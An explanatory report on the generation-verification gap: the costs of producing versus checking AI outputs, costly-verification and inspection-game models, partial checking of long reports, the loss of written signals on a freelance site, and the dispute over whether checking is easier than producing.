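# The generation-verification gap: AI outputs that are cheap to produce and costly to check

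## What producing and checking an AI output cost

The generation-verification gap is the difference between what it takes to produce a piece of work and what it takes to check whether it is any good. Researchers apply the phrase to language models, the AI systems that write text and code, and to the work people do with them.

A language model writes a 3,000-word supply contract as roughly 4,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies price text. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* page lists a price of $20 per million output tokens, so the draft costs about eight cents. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists a speed of about 54 tokens per second for the earlier Claude Opus 5, which would produce the draft in about 75 seconds. Any reasoning the model writes first adds to both figures. A lawyer who has to decide whether the client can sign the contract then needs perhaps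 an hour to compare each clause with what the parties agreed, look up the statutes it cites, and check for missing clauses.

Five terms describe this situation:

- The generation cost, *g*, is what it takes to produce one candidate output, whether or not it is any good.
- The verification cost, *v*, is what it takes to decide whether one candidate is good enough to rely on.
- The base rate, *p*, is the share of candidates that are good before anyone checks them.
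- A false acceptance is a bad output that passes the check, such as a contract with no liability cap that the lawyer approves anyway.
- A false rejection is a good output that fails the check.

Both costs can be in minutes or in money, as long as they are in the same unit.

### Three meanings of one phrase

Writers use the term "generation-verification gap" in conflicting ways, which is part of what makes reading about it difficult.

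Some people use "generation-verification gap" to mean that an output is cheap to produce and expensive to check, as with the contract. We call this the cost gap. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that AI has cut the cost of producing a plausible paper, review or survey, and that the cost of checking one has not fallen to match.

Others mean nearly the reverse, that a model judges answers more accurately than it produces them. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?". This report calls that the verification advantage, and researchers have measured it in many models. Davidson and colleagues warn that even this usage covers several phenomena, because the advantage has different causes in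 recognising a fact, checking a computation and telling good prose from bad.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) gives the gap a narrower meaning, for cases where a model answers the same question many times and a checker picks one answer. The gap is the share of questions for which at least one of the model's *K* answers is correct, minus the share for which the checker picks a correct one. If at least one answer is correct on 80% of questions and the checker picks a correct one on 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points. Here, "selection shortfall" refers to this narrower gap.

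These labels are not standard and are used here only for clarity. A large verification advantage makes it more promising to have AI check AI. A large cost gap puts a burden on whoever does the checking, and a large selection shortfall means that correct answers are produced but not selected.

### The cost of one good output

Suppose someone generates a candidate, checks it, throws it away if it is bad, and repeats until one passes. For now the check is perfect. Each attempt costs *g* + *v* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Let *N* be the expected number of attempts. The first attempt always happens, and with probability 1 − *p* it fails and the person is back at the start, so *N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*. The expected cost of one good output is therefore

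(*g* + *v*) / *p*.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to compare language models by the cost of a correct answer, but the numerator of its formula includes only the cost of an attempt, not the cost of checking it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which has an answer key, but elsewhere checking can make up most of the total cost.

In an invented example, a person produces an item at a cost of 100 and gets it right 80% of the time. An AI system produces one at a cost of 0.1 but gets it right less often. Checking an item costs 10 in every case.

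| Producer | *g* | *v* | *p* | Attempts per good item | Cost per good item | Checking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 137.5 | 12.5 |
| AI | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| AI | 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 20 | 202 | 200 |

An AI system that is right one time in five easily beats the person, even though it fails four times as often as the person does, but one that is right one time in twenty loses. The two break even at a base rate *p* of about 0.073, where 10.1/*p* equals 137.5.

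Checking has gone from 9% of the cost of an attempt to 99%. At *p* = 0.2, making generation free would now reduce the total cost only from 50.5 to 50. Halving the cost of a check would reduce it to 25.5, and doubling the base rate would do about the same. The total at *p* = 0.2 is less than half of what it was, but the cost of checking per good item has quadrupled, from 12.5 to 50 (last column). It would have stayed the same only if the AI system were right as often as the person.

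None of this is a problem when outputs are easy to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* gives the example of factoring. Recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product is practically impossible, but confirming a proposed answer takes a split second. If *v* in the table were 0.1 instead of 10, a good item from the AI system that fails nineteen times in twenty would cost 4.

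In *GDPval*, OpenAI researchers Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to real office work. They had professionals compare models' work with human experts' work on 220 tasks from 44 occupations. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, worth $361, and reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes, worth $86. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, beat the expert 39% of the time. On model charges alone, it was 474 times cheaper than the expert, but it was only 1.63 times cheaper if a professional reviewed each attempt and asked for another until one was satisfactory. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the same procedure cost nearly twice as much as having the expert do the task.

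These figures are rough, with biases in both directions. Patwardhan and colleagues made the AI look worse by counting its work as a success only if it was better than the expert's, though many of the losing deliverables were usable, and by not counting the review of the expert's own work. They made it look better by leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Newer models win more often, so the 39% success rate is out of date. But Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review time limits the gain from a higher success rate. If every draft were perfect and someone still reviewed each one, the work would go at most 3.6 times as fast as before, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Making generation instant as well would raise that to 3.7.

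The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every task, which is rarely true. In *HYPE-EDIT-1*, Chan and Allen (2026) tested image-editing models on 100 marketing and design tasks, allowing up to four attempts at each and counting about 28 cents for the 20 seconds a person needs to inspect an image. One model cost three cents an image and passed 35.6% of the time. Putting those averages into the formula gives about 87 cents per successful edit, but Chan and Allen arrive at $1.42. Their figure is higher because some edits almost never succeed and use up all four attempts. The cap on attempts does not explain the difference, since it cancels out when *p* is constant. (The lowest cost per successful edit, 66 cents, went to a model that charges 15 cents an image and is made by Chan and Allen's company.) *The Retry Tax* (2026) studies this effect and finds that easy tasks leave the queue early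 while hard ones remain, so each round raises the cost of one more success.

### What a pass is worth when the check makes mistakes

Real checks let some bad work through. If a check accepts 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, the chance that an accepted item is good depends on what share of the items were good before the check, so it isn't necessarily 90%.

Take 1,000 candidates at *p* = 0.05. Fifty are good, and 45 of those pass. The other 950 are bad, and 95 of those pass. Of the 140 accepted items only 45 are good, or 32%. In general the share of accepted items that are good is

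0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)),

which comes to 97% at *p* = 0.8, to 69% at *p* = 0.2 and to 32% at *p* = 0.05. The checker has not become careless. The same person applying the same standard to a worse pile of candidates ends up approving mostly bad work. To get back to 97% at a base rate of 0.05, the check would have to accept about 0.13% of bad items instead of 10%.

Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, find the same problem in a mathematical model of AI systems that search for new knowledge, keep whatever passes a check and train on it. Once the systems have made the easy discoveries, valid new results become rarer among the candidates, and a false acceptance rate that was harmless at the start can let in errors faster than discoveries.

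Trying again does not solve this problem. An answer that first passes after a long run of failures deserves extra suspicion, because the failures are evidence that the problem is hard for the model and that *p* is low. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this result for mathematical problems. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds a penalty for each false acceptance, such as accepting a program that passes its tests despite a subtle bug. It finds that the best number of attempts is then small even if attempts are free, and zero if the penalty is high enough.

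The example also illustrates the three meanings of the gap. At *p* = 0.2, a check costs a hundred times as much as a candidate, which is a cost gap. The checker is right 90% of the time and the producer 20%, which is a verification advantage. If the AI system makes ten attempts at each task, at least one is good on 89% of tasks. But a checker that takes the first attempt that passes ends up with a good one on only 66%, a selection shortfall of 23 points. So two people could both describe this system correctly, one reporting that checking is more accurate than producing and the other that checking is the bottleneck.

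The fixed 90% and 10% are simplifications. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds, on three sets of programming problems, that the rate of false acceptance varies with the accuracy of the model that wrote the code. The rate also depends on how long the checker keeps looking. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed a defect shrinks exponentially with time. Suppose a defect takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, and a missed one takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate does best to check until the chance of passing on a defect falls to 0.85%, whatever the initial error rate. A better model therefore saves this worker time but doesn't make the finished work any less likely to contain a defect, at least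 until the model is good enough that its drafts aren't worth checking.

The result depends on that particular search curve and on the worker knowing the error rate, which in practice people mostly don't. Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems at the Georgia Institute of Technology, says that people can usually tell when they have finished creating something, but "when to stop verification is less obvious" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*).

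### Who pays for the checking

So far, one party has borne both *g* and *v*. A programmer who generates a script and tests it, for example, will give up on the AI system if the sum gets too high. When the producer and the checker are different people, a high sum does less to discourage use of the system.

Inside a firm, the worker usually does the checking, and the firm bears most of the loss from errors the check misses. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. In the paper's illustrative numbers, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution, so the worker has less reason to check than the institution would like. Delegating the task can then be good for the worker and bad for the institution, even when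 no one is lazy or misinformed. This is most likely to happen with workers who are poor at spotting AI errors. The model also predicts that a slight difference in checking ability can move a worker abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it entirely.

Feigh's essay, which the Kansas Press Association republished as *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), describes people trying to regain authority over work they have partly delegated while they still answer for the final product. If they skip the check, the errors have to be dealt with later, often by someone else. Lijo proposes weighing the time saved against the time spent on these errors. If an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra defects per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if a defect takes less than 600 minutes to deal with (18 divided by 0.03). A time study that stops when the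 worker hands over the document will record the 18 minutes saved but not the time later spent on defects.

According to Ma, a reader checking a research paper has to identify its main claims, find the evidence for each, recover assumptions the author left unstated, and see whether the evidence supports the claims. The author sets out the argument only once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to reconstruct it. Unless they can trust one another's checks, twenty careful readers will spend a total of 200, in the table's units, checking a document that took 0.1 to produce.

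With submissions, an outsider produces the item and the recipient has to judge it. Economists model this as a decision-maker facing a better-informed party. Ma argues that the expense of producing a plausible paper used to work as a rough filter. The imperfect check from the example accepts one worthless item in ten, so if a worthless but plausible item costs 100 to produce, it is worth submitting only for someone who would gain more than 1,000 from its acceptance. If it costs 0.1 to produce, any gain above 1 is enough. The recipient pays 10 to check it in either case.

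## The costly-verification model and what cheap claims do to it

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied a lender who cannot see how well a borrower's business did. The borrower can falsely claim that it did badly, and an audit costs money. The best contract resembles ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender audits only if the borrower doesn't pay it. Chen, Hu and Yang (2022), in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification*, date the literature on costly verification from that work. In its models, a decision-maker (the principal) can pay to check whether a claim made by a better-informed party (the agent) is true.

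Townsend's model relies on payments between a lender and a borrower. A journal editor or a hiring manager usually can't charge people for making claims or pay them to be honest. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) replaces this setup with one in which several agents compete and no money changes hands. This version is the closest to the situation of an editor or manager with many claims to check.

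### One prize and one check

Suppose a funding agency has one grant, and several researchers want it, however little the agency would gain from funding them. Funding researcher *i* is worth *t* to the agency, and only the researcher knows *t*. The agency knows the distribution of these values, where *F*(*x*) is the probability that a researcher's value is below *x*. Claims are free to make. A check costs *c* (the verification cost, written *v* in the previous section) and reveals the researcher's true value. The agency announces its rule in advance and keeps to it.

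If the agency gave the grant to whoever made the highest claim, everyone would claim the maximum. It could check the highest claim every time, which would make lying pointless, but it would then sometimes pay more for a check than the grant could return. The best rule, which Ben-Porath and colleagues call a favored-agent mechanism, checks less often:

1. The agency names one researcher as the favored agent and sets a threshold.
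2. It subtracts the cost of a check from each claim. If nobody except the favored agent is above the threshold, the favored agent gets the grant and the agency checks no one.
3. If somebody else is above the threshold, the agency checks whoever has the highest claim after costs, and that person gets the grant if the claim is true.

A researcher who isn't favored gains nothing by exaggerating, because an exaggerated claim can win only by being the highest, and the agency checks the highest. Understating only makes winning less likely. If the others are all below the threshold, the favored researcher gets the grant whatever they claim. If one of the others is above it, the favored researcher faces the same check as everyone else. So honesty is a best choice even for a researcher who has read all the other applications. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner,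 2019) shows that any honest rule in this model has an equivalent for which this is also true, with the same expected checking costs, but that the equivalence fails once checks are imperfect.

To find the threshold, suppose the best of the other claims, after costs, is *x*. Giving the grant to the favored agent unchecked returns the average value, E(*t*). Checking the best claimant returns E max(*t* − *c*, *x*), where *t* is the favored agent's value. The threshold is the *x* at which the two are equal. If we write it as *t*\* − *c*, the condition becomes

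E max(*t*, *t*\*) − E(*t*) = *c*.

The left side is the average amount by which a value falls short of *t*\*, counting zero when it doesn't, and this equals the area under *F* from the lowest possible value up to *t*\*. So *t*\* is the point at which

∫ *F*(*x*) d*x* = *c*, integrating from the lowest value to *t*\*.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then *F*(*x*) = *x*, the area is *t*\*²/2, and *t*\* = √(2*c*) for any *c* up to 0.5. With two researchers who cost the same to check, the agency checks no one when the unfavored researcher's value is below *t*\*, which happens with probability √(2*c*).

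| *c* | *t*\* | Chance of no check | Agency's expected return, best rule | Return if it always checks the higher claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.649 | 0.647 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 40% | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.167 |

Here *c* is the cost of a check divided by the most the grant could be worth. For a $20 check, *c* is 0.02 if the grant is worth up to $1,000 and 0.5 if it is worth up to $40. In the second case, the agency does best by giving the grant to the favored agent without checking.

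The model already assumes that claims cost nothing to make, so AI can't break it by making them easier to produce. The agency also makes at most one check, however many researchers apply. With *c* = 0.02, increasing the number of applicants from two to 100 raises the agency's expected return from 0.649 to about 0.97, although with 100 it will almost certainly make that one check. In the previous section's formula, each candidate that failed added the cost of another check. Here the agency can rank applicants by their honest claims, and needs at most one check to keep those claims honest.

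If cheap AI output is a problem for people who receive claims, then, it has to be because some other assumption has failed.

### What one check depends on

The model has one prize, so the agency can ignore the losing claims. Someone who receives reports of software faults can't, because each report needs its own decision and a true one is worth acting on regardless of the others. Chen and colleagues describe a single-agent version of the model, in which the principal can keep the prize and get a value *R* from it. If *R* = 0.5, *c* = 0.02 and values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the principal turns down claims below 0.52 and checks the other 48%. A thousand separate decisions of this kind take about 480 checks, and two thousand take about 960, even if every agent is perfectly honest. These figures assume that *c* stays the same as the number of checks grows, which it won't if everyone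 is competing for the same few experts.

Agents can also sometimes change *c* themselves. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that an agent who is costly to check is more likely to become the favored one, so agents have a reason to make checking harder. Suppose two researchers each cost 0.02 to check and the agency favors the first. The second wins 48% of the time. If the second can raise their checking cost to 0.08, the agency's best response is to favor them instead, which raises their chance of winning to 52% and lowers the agency's expected return from 0.649 to 0.635. The effects are small, but making a document longer and more intricate used to take work, and a language model can do it with almost no effort from the researcher.

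The agent also has to know something about the value of what they submit, because a check in this model reveals what the agent knows. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that if this knowledge doesn't settle the value, *t* can stand for the expected value given what the agent knows. That works for a researcher with a good but uncertain idea, but not for people who submit AI output they haven't read. They know only the base rate, so their honest claims would all be identical ("this has a 5% chance of being right") and the principal would learn nothing from comparing them. To find a good output, the principal has to check the submissions one after another, as in the previous section, at an average cost of *c*/*p*.

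In the favored-agent mechanism, an unfavored researcher below the threshold gets nothing whether they lie or tell the truth. The model assumes that people who are indifferent between the two tell the truth. But if lying carries no penalty and the check misses even a few lies, a lie has a small chance of winning and is strictly better than the truth.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that a slightly noisy check does only slight damage, provided the principal adjusts the rule. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, work out the adjustment in a related model. Their principal sees the winner's true value at no cost after handing over the prize, but can take back only a fraction *d* of the prize from a liar. The same mathematics covers a principal who catches a lie with probability *d* and then takes back the whole prize.

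If the prize goes to whoever makes the highest claim, every applicant claims the maximum despite the penalty, and the winner is random. To keep applicants honest, the principal has to give the worst applicant at least 1 − *d* times the best applicant's chance of winning. When there are many applicants, the best rule is to shortlist everyone who claims to be above a bar, plus a random fraction of those who admit to being below it, and then pick the winner from the shortlist at random.

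Under their condition, if values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the principal's expected return is 1/(1 + √(1 − *d*)) once there are enough applicants. If the principal catches 90% of lies (*d* = 0.9), the return is 0.76, and applicants beyond the sixth add nothing. With perfect checks, the return would keep rising towards 1 as more people applied. A false acceptance rate of 10% therefore removes most of the benefit of having many applicants.

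### When the principal can't promise to check

The favored-agent mechanism requires the agency to keep its promise to check, even though everyone is honest and the check never catches anyone. The agency would save *c* each time by skipping it. An institution with written procedures may still do the check, but a volunteer with a backlog may not, and people who expect it to be skipped have no reason to stay honest.

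Game theorists study this as the inspection game. According to Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, the field began with the analysis of arms control in the 1960s and spread to auditing and environmental surveillance. In a simple version, one agent submits one item, and "cheating" means submitting a bad item as if it were sound. Four quantities matter:

- *c* is the principal's cost of checking the item. A check always catches a cheat.
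- *L* is the principal's loss from relying on a bad item unchecked. It is larger than *c*.
- *G* is what the agent gains by cheating and getting away with it, compared with being honest.
- *P* is what the agent loses by cheating and getting caught, also compared with being honest.

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the principal always checks, the agent stays honest, and then checking is a waste. If the principal never checks, the agent cheats, and then checking is worthwhile. As *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains, one side would always want to switch, so in equilibrium both randomise. Let *x* be the probability that the agent cheats. The principal is willing to randomise only if checking costs as much as not checking, *c* = *xL*, so

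*x* = *c*/*L*.

Let *y* be the probability that the principal checks. The agent is willing to randomise only if the expected gain from cheating equals the expected penalty, (1 − *y*)*G* = *yP*, so

*y* = *G*/(*G* + *P*).

If a check costs 10 and a bad item does 200 in damage, the agent cheats 5% of the time. The principal checks 10% of items if the penalty is nine times the gain from cheating, and half if the two are equal. As the penalty *P* falls to zero, as it does when the agent uses a throwaway account, the share *y* of items that the principal has to check rises to 100%.

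Each side's rate depends only on the other side's payoffs, which *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats as a key finding about the game. In this model, a heavier penalty therefore reduces how often the principal needs to check, but not how often the other side cheats. Lowering the cost of checking does reduce cheating. Whatever the penalty, the principal's expected loss is *c* per item, so it does no better than by checking every item.

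If the principal can instead commit to a checking rate slightly above *G*/(*G* + *P*), cheating becomes unprofitable, and the principal spends on average only about that fraction of *c* per item, or about a tenth when *P* = 9*G*. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reports a similar result for an inspector who spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as visits remain. But when *P* is zero, the rate that deters cheating is 100%, so commitment does not reduce the amount of checking needed.

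AI raises *G*, the gain from cheating, by reducing the effort needed to produce a plausible bad item. If *P* is 9 and effortless generation raises *G* from 1 to 9, the checking rate has to rise from 10% to 50%, while the share of cheats stays at 5%.

That assumes the principal can check half of what arrives. Suppose a reviewer can check 200 items a month, with *G* = 1 and *P* = 9 as before. At 1,000 submissions a month, the reviewer can check up to 20% and needs to check 10% to deter cheating. At 4,000, the reviewer can check only 5%, so submitters gain on average by cheating, and the share of cheats goes from 5% to 100%. Real people vary in how willing they are to cheat, so I expect the change to be less abrupt outside the model, but the example shows how a moderate rise in volume could do a lot of damage.

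### Checking part of a long report

So far, one check has been enough to settle the whole item. Ben-Porath and colleagues mention a weaker kind of check, in which the agent's information is spread across many documents and the principal reads a random selection. They leave open the case where checks are neither nearly perfect nor worthless. This is the usual case for AI-written reports, which can contain dozens of factual claims when the reader has time to look up only five.

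Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, work out how much a partial check tells the reader. A report contains *n* claims. A sound report has no false ones and a bad report has *f*. The reader picks *b* claims at random, checks them perfectly, and passes the report if all of them hold up. A bad report passes if every false claim is among those the reader didn't pick, which has probability

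*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*),

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims out of *n*. With *p* as the base rate of sound reports, the probability that a report is sound given that it passed is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

The predictive value of a pass is the probability that a report is sound, given that the reader's checks found no errors. If a report has 40 claims, two of them false, and a reader checks five at random, the chance of missing both false claims is 35/40 × 34/39, or 76%. If half of all reports are sound and the rest each have two false claims out of 40, a pass raises the reader's confidence that a report is sound from 50% to only 57%. If only 5% are sound, a pass raises it from 5% to 6.5%.

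The next table applies the formulas to reports of different lengths, with two false claims in each bad report and *p* = 0.5.

| Claims in the report | Bad reports that pass a check of 5 | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for 80% | Checks needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 82% | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 55% | 64% | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 76% | 57% | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 88% | 53% | 40 | 53 |

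To be 80% sure, the reader has to check half the claims, however long the report is. The verification cost *c* therefore grows with the report's length instead of staying fixed, and the producer chooses that length. Someone who wants to get two false claims past a reader can make them harder to find by adding 70 true ones.

Whether 80% is enough depends on the stakes. If the reader gains *V* by relying on a sound report and loses *L* by relying on a bad one, Bańka and Chudziak show that the reader should accept a report that passes only if the pass's predictive value is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*). If *L* is four times *V*, the threshold is 80%. Five checks are then enough for a ten-claim report but far too few for a twenty-claim one.

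Bańka and Chudziak also ran the procedure on FEVEROUS, a collection of factual claims labeled by whether the accompanying evidence supports them. They built artificial reports from these claims, 1,000 sound and 1,000 bad ones for each setting, and simulated 20 partial checks of each. When each bad report had two false claims and each check covered five claims, lengthening the reports from 10 claims to 80 raised the share of bad reports that passed from 22% to 88%. The share of all reports that passed rose from 61% to 94%, so someone who saw only the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. The share of passing reports that were sound fell from 82% to 53%. When 20% of the claims in a bad report were false at every length, that share fell only from 82% to 76%. The large drop is specific to long reports with few errors, which are what a fairly good model produces.

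The experiment adds little to the formula. The labels served as a perfect checker and the samples were random, so the results matched the arithmetic, as they had to. Bańka and Chudziak didn't test real AI-written reports or real reviewers. Reviewers will do better than random sampling if they first check the claims most likely to be wrong, and worse if they misjudge claims. Errors in real reports also cluster, and some matter far more than others.

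For simplicity, the model holds the share of sound reports at 50% whatever their length, which probably makes long reports look better than they are. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being false, 82% of ten-claim reports would be free of errors, compared with 20% of eighty-claim reports.

### When effort was the evidence

In practice, many principals have checked very little and relied instead on the effort behind a claim, which the favored-agent model leaves out. Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains how such effort can be informative even if nobody verifies anything. Employers can infer ability from an application only as long as a good one takes real effort, and takes less for able people than for others, so that only the able find it worth the trouble.

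Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to such a signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications to those jobs. It includes periods before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals, and the data record which applications used it.

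Galdin and Silbert measured the signal by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the specific job. Proposals that a worker had copied almost word for word from another of their own applications got no credit for engagement. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, so the effort was small.

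Before ChatGPT, proposals were still informative. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher scores for it, and those with higher scores were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67.

In the later sample, from March 2024 on, the same improvement was worth $14.85, and a higher score no longer predicted a five-star job. Proposals written with the site's tool had an average score of 11.88, against 5.16 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among the proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

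Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that the number employers considered rose only from about 12 to about 17.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of losing the signal from AI's other effects on freelance coding. So Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the same market with no written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and the workers' total surplus by 4%.

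Employers' surplus rose by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for less able workers, and the combined surplus of employers and workers fell by 1%. This simulation is also an extreme case, since $14.85 is not zero. For small coding jobs, the loss of the signal mostly moved work from able people to less able ones. Losing it might do more harm where a bad hire can cause serious damage.

Experiments on other kinds of application have similar results. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that AI improves weaker applicants' cover letters the most but doesn't get them more interviews, because the improvement is mainly in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. In a study described by Columbia Business School, AI modestly reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones, by 4–9%.

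A signal that becomes easier to fake doesn't have to disappear, because able people can respond by producing more of it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models this response, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose being taken for an able worker is worth 10, and each unit of application quality costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. Five units are enough to stand out, because imitating them would cost the less able worker the full 10. The able worker spends 5. Now AI cuts the costs to 0.4 and 0.5. Standing out takes 20 units, and the able worker spends 8. The employer learns exactly what it learned before, but the able worker is worse off even though each unit costs less. The able worker's spending depends on the ratio between the two costs, which AI has moved from 1:2 to 4:5.

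The alternative in Vaccari's model is evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Able workers have their largest cost advantage there, so they use it first and add written material only when the trial is too short to establish their ability. But somebody has to run the trial, which brings back the cost that written applications used to spare the employer. Longer trials don't always help. Vaccari finds cases in which a higher minimum trial capacity leaves the employer knowing less. In these cases, the company selling the AI tool responds by changing the tool's design and prices to serve less able applicants instead of able ones, which makes the two groups' applications indistinguishable.

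## The dispute over whether checking is easier than producing

Delegating work makes little sense if checking it takes as much effort as doing it oneself. Many AI researchers assume that checking is usually much easier, and some support this with P ≠ NP, the conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve some problems whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, disputed that argument in a short online post. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, defended the assumption in the comments. Much of their disagreement arises because "checking" covers several tasks of very different difficulty.

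### What P ≠ NP covers

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows as the input gets longer. A question is in the class P if a computer can always answer it in fewer steps than some fixed power of the input's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. For example, the question "Is this list in alphabetical order?" is in P.

A harder question is whether some selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. For the list 3, 34, 4, 12, 5, 2 and the target 9, one does, because 4 + 5 = 9. A list of 60 numbers has about 10¹⁸ possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need 37 years. Better methods exist, but when the numbers are long, every known method takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the list. Checking whether a proposed selection adds up to the target, however, takes at most 59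 additions.

A selection that hits the target is a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a "yes" quick to confirm. NP is the class of questions whose "yes" answers all have one. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a fast checking procedure *V* such that, for every input *x*,

the answer is yes if and only if *some* certificate *w* makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept.

Here too, "fast" means that the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the length of *x*, and the length of the certificate must also stay below a fixed power of that length. The class co-NP is defined the same way, except that the answer is yes if and only if *every* *w* makes *V*(*x*, *w*) accept. "Does every selection miss the target?" is in co-NP. One selection that hits the target proves that the answer is no, but a "yes" is a claim about all 10¹⁸ selections, and nobody knows of a certificate for it that is always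 short.

Every question in P is also in NP. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that at least one question in NP is not in P. *our thoughts on pnp* (2020) cites polls by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch that found 80% support for the conjecture, and higher support among people who had worked on it more. But nobody has proved it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* explains that a proof has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

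Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't show that checking is easy in general, because NP is defined to include only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Many problems don't seem to meet that requirement. If someone reports that exactly 4,211 selections hit the target, no known method can always confirm that number quickly.

The theory also leaves out differences that matter in practice. A check that takes *n*¹⁰ steps counts as fast, but for an input of length 1,000 that is 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion steps per second about 30 trillion years. The theory describes how work grows with input length, so it has no bearing on whether a lawyer can check one 3,000-word contract faster than another lawyer could write it.

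### A program that halts

Wentworth's post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), makes the point about the entry requirement and adds an example in which producing is easier than checking. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but verifying that a given program halts is, in Wentworth's word, "uncomputable". Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If one existed, someone could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

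Several commenters objected that Wentworth's example compares writing one program with checking all programs. A program with no loops and no recursive calls always halts, and a reader can see that at a glance. So programs that are trivial to write are mostly trivial to check. To support Wentworth's conclusion, the example would need particular programs that are easy to write but hard to check.

Another objection is that in complexity theory, "checking" means checking a certificate, and Wentworth's producer doesn't supply one. If the producer has to supply a program and a proof that it halts, the producer has to find the proof and the checker only has to read it. One commenter formalizes this argument. Suppose an algorithm *A* finds a proof whenever there is one and reports failure otherwise. A checker who has *A* can ignore the producer's proof, run *A*, and accept if it finds a proof, so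 checking never has to take more work than producing.

This argument is valid, but it assumes that the checker has *A* and knows that it is reliable. A language model that writes good contracts 20% of the time is not reliable, and running it again wouldn't tell a client whether the first contract was good. The argument also uses "producing" to mean finding an answer and a proof that it is right, whereas the generation cost *g* is the cost of one attempt, good or bad. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a cost gap between generating and checking.

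A better example, also from the comments, is the semiprime, a number that is the product of two primes. It is easy to produce a large one by multiplying two large primes. Checking that a stranger's number is a semiprime is very hard, because no known method does it in general without factoring the number. In John D. Cook's factoring example, checking is easy because the checker is given the two primes and only has to multiply them.

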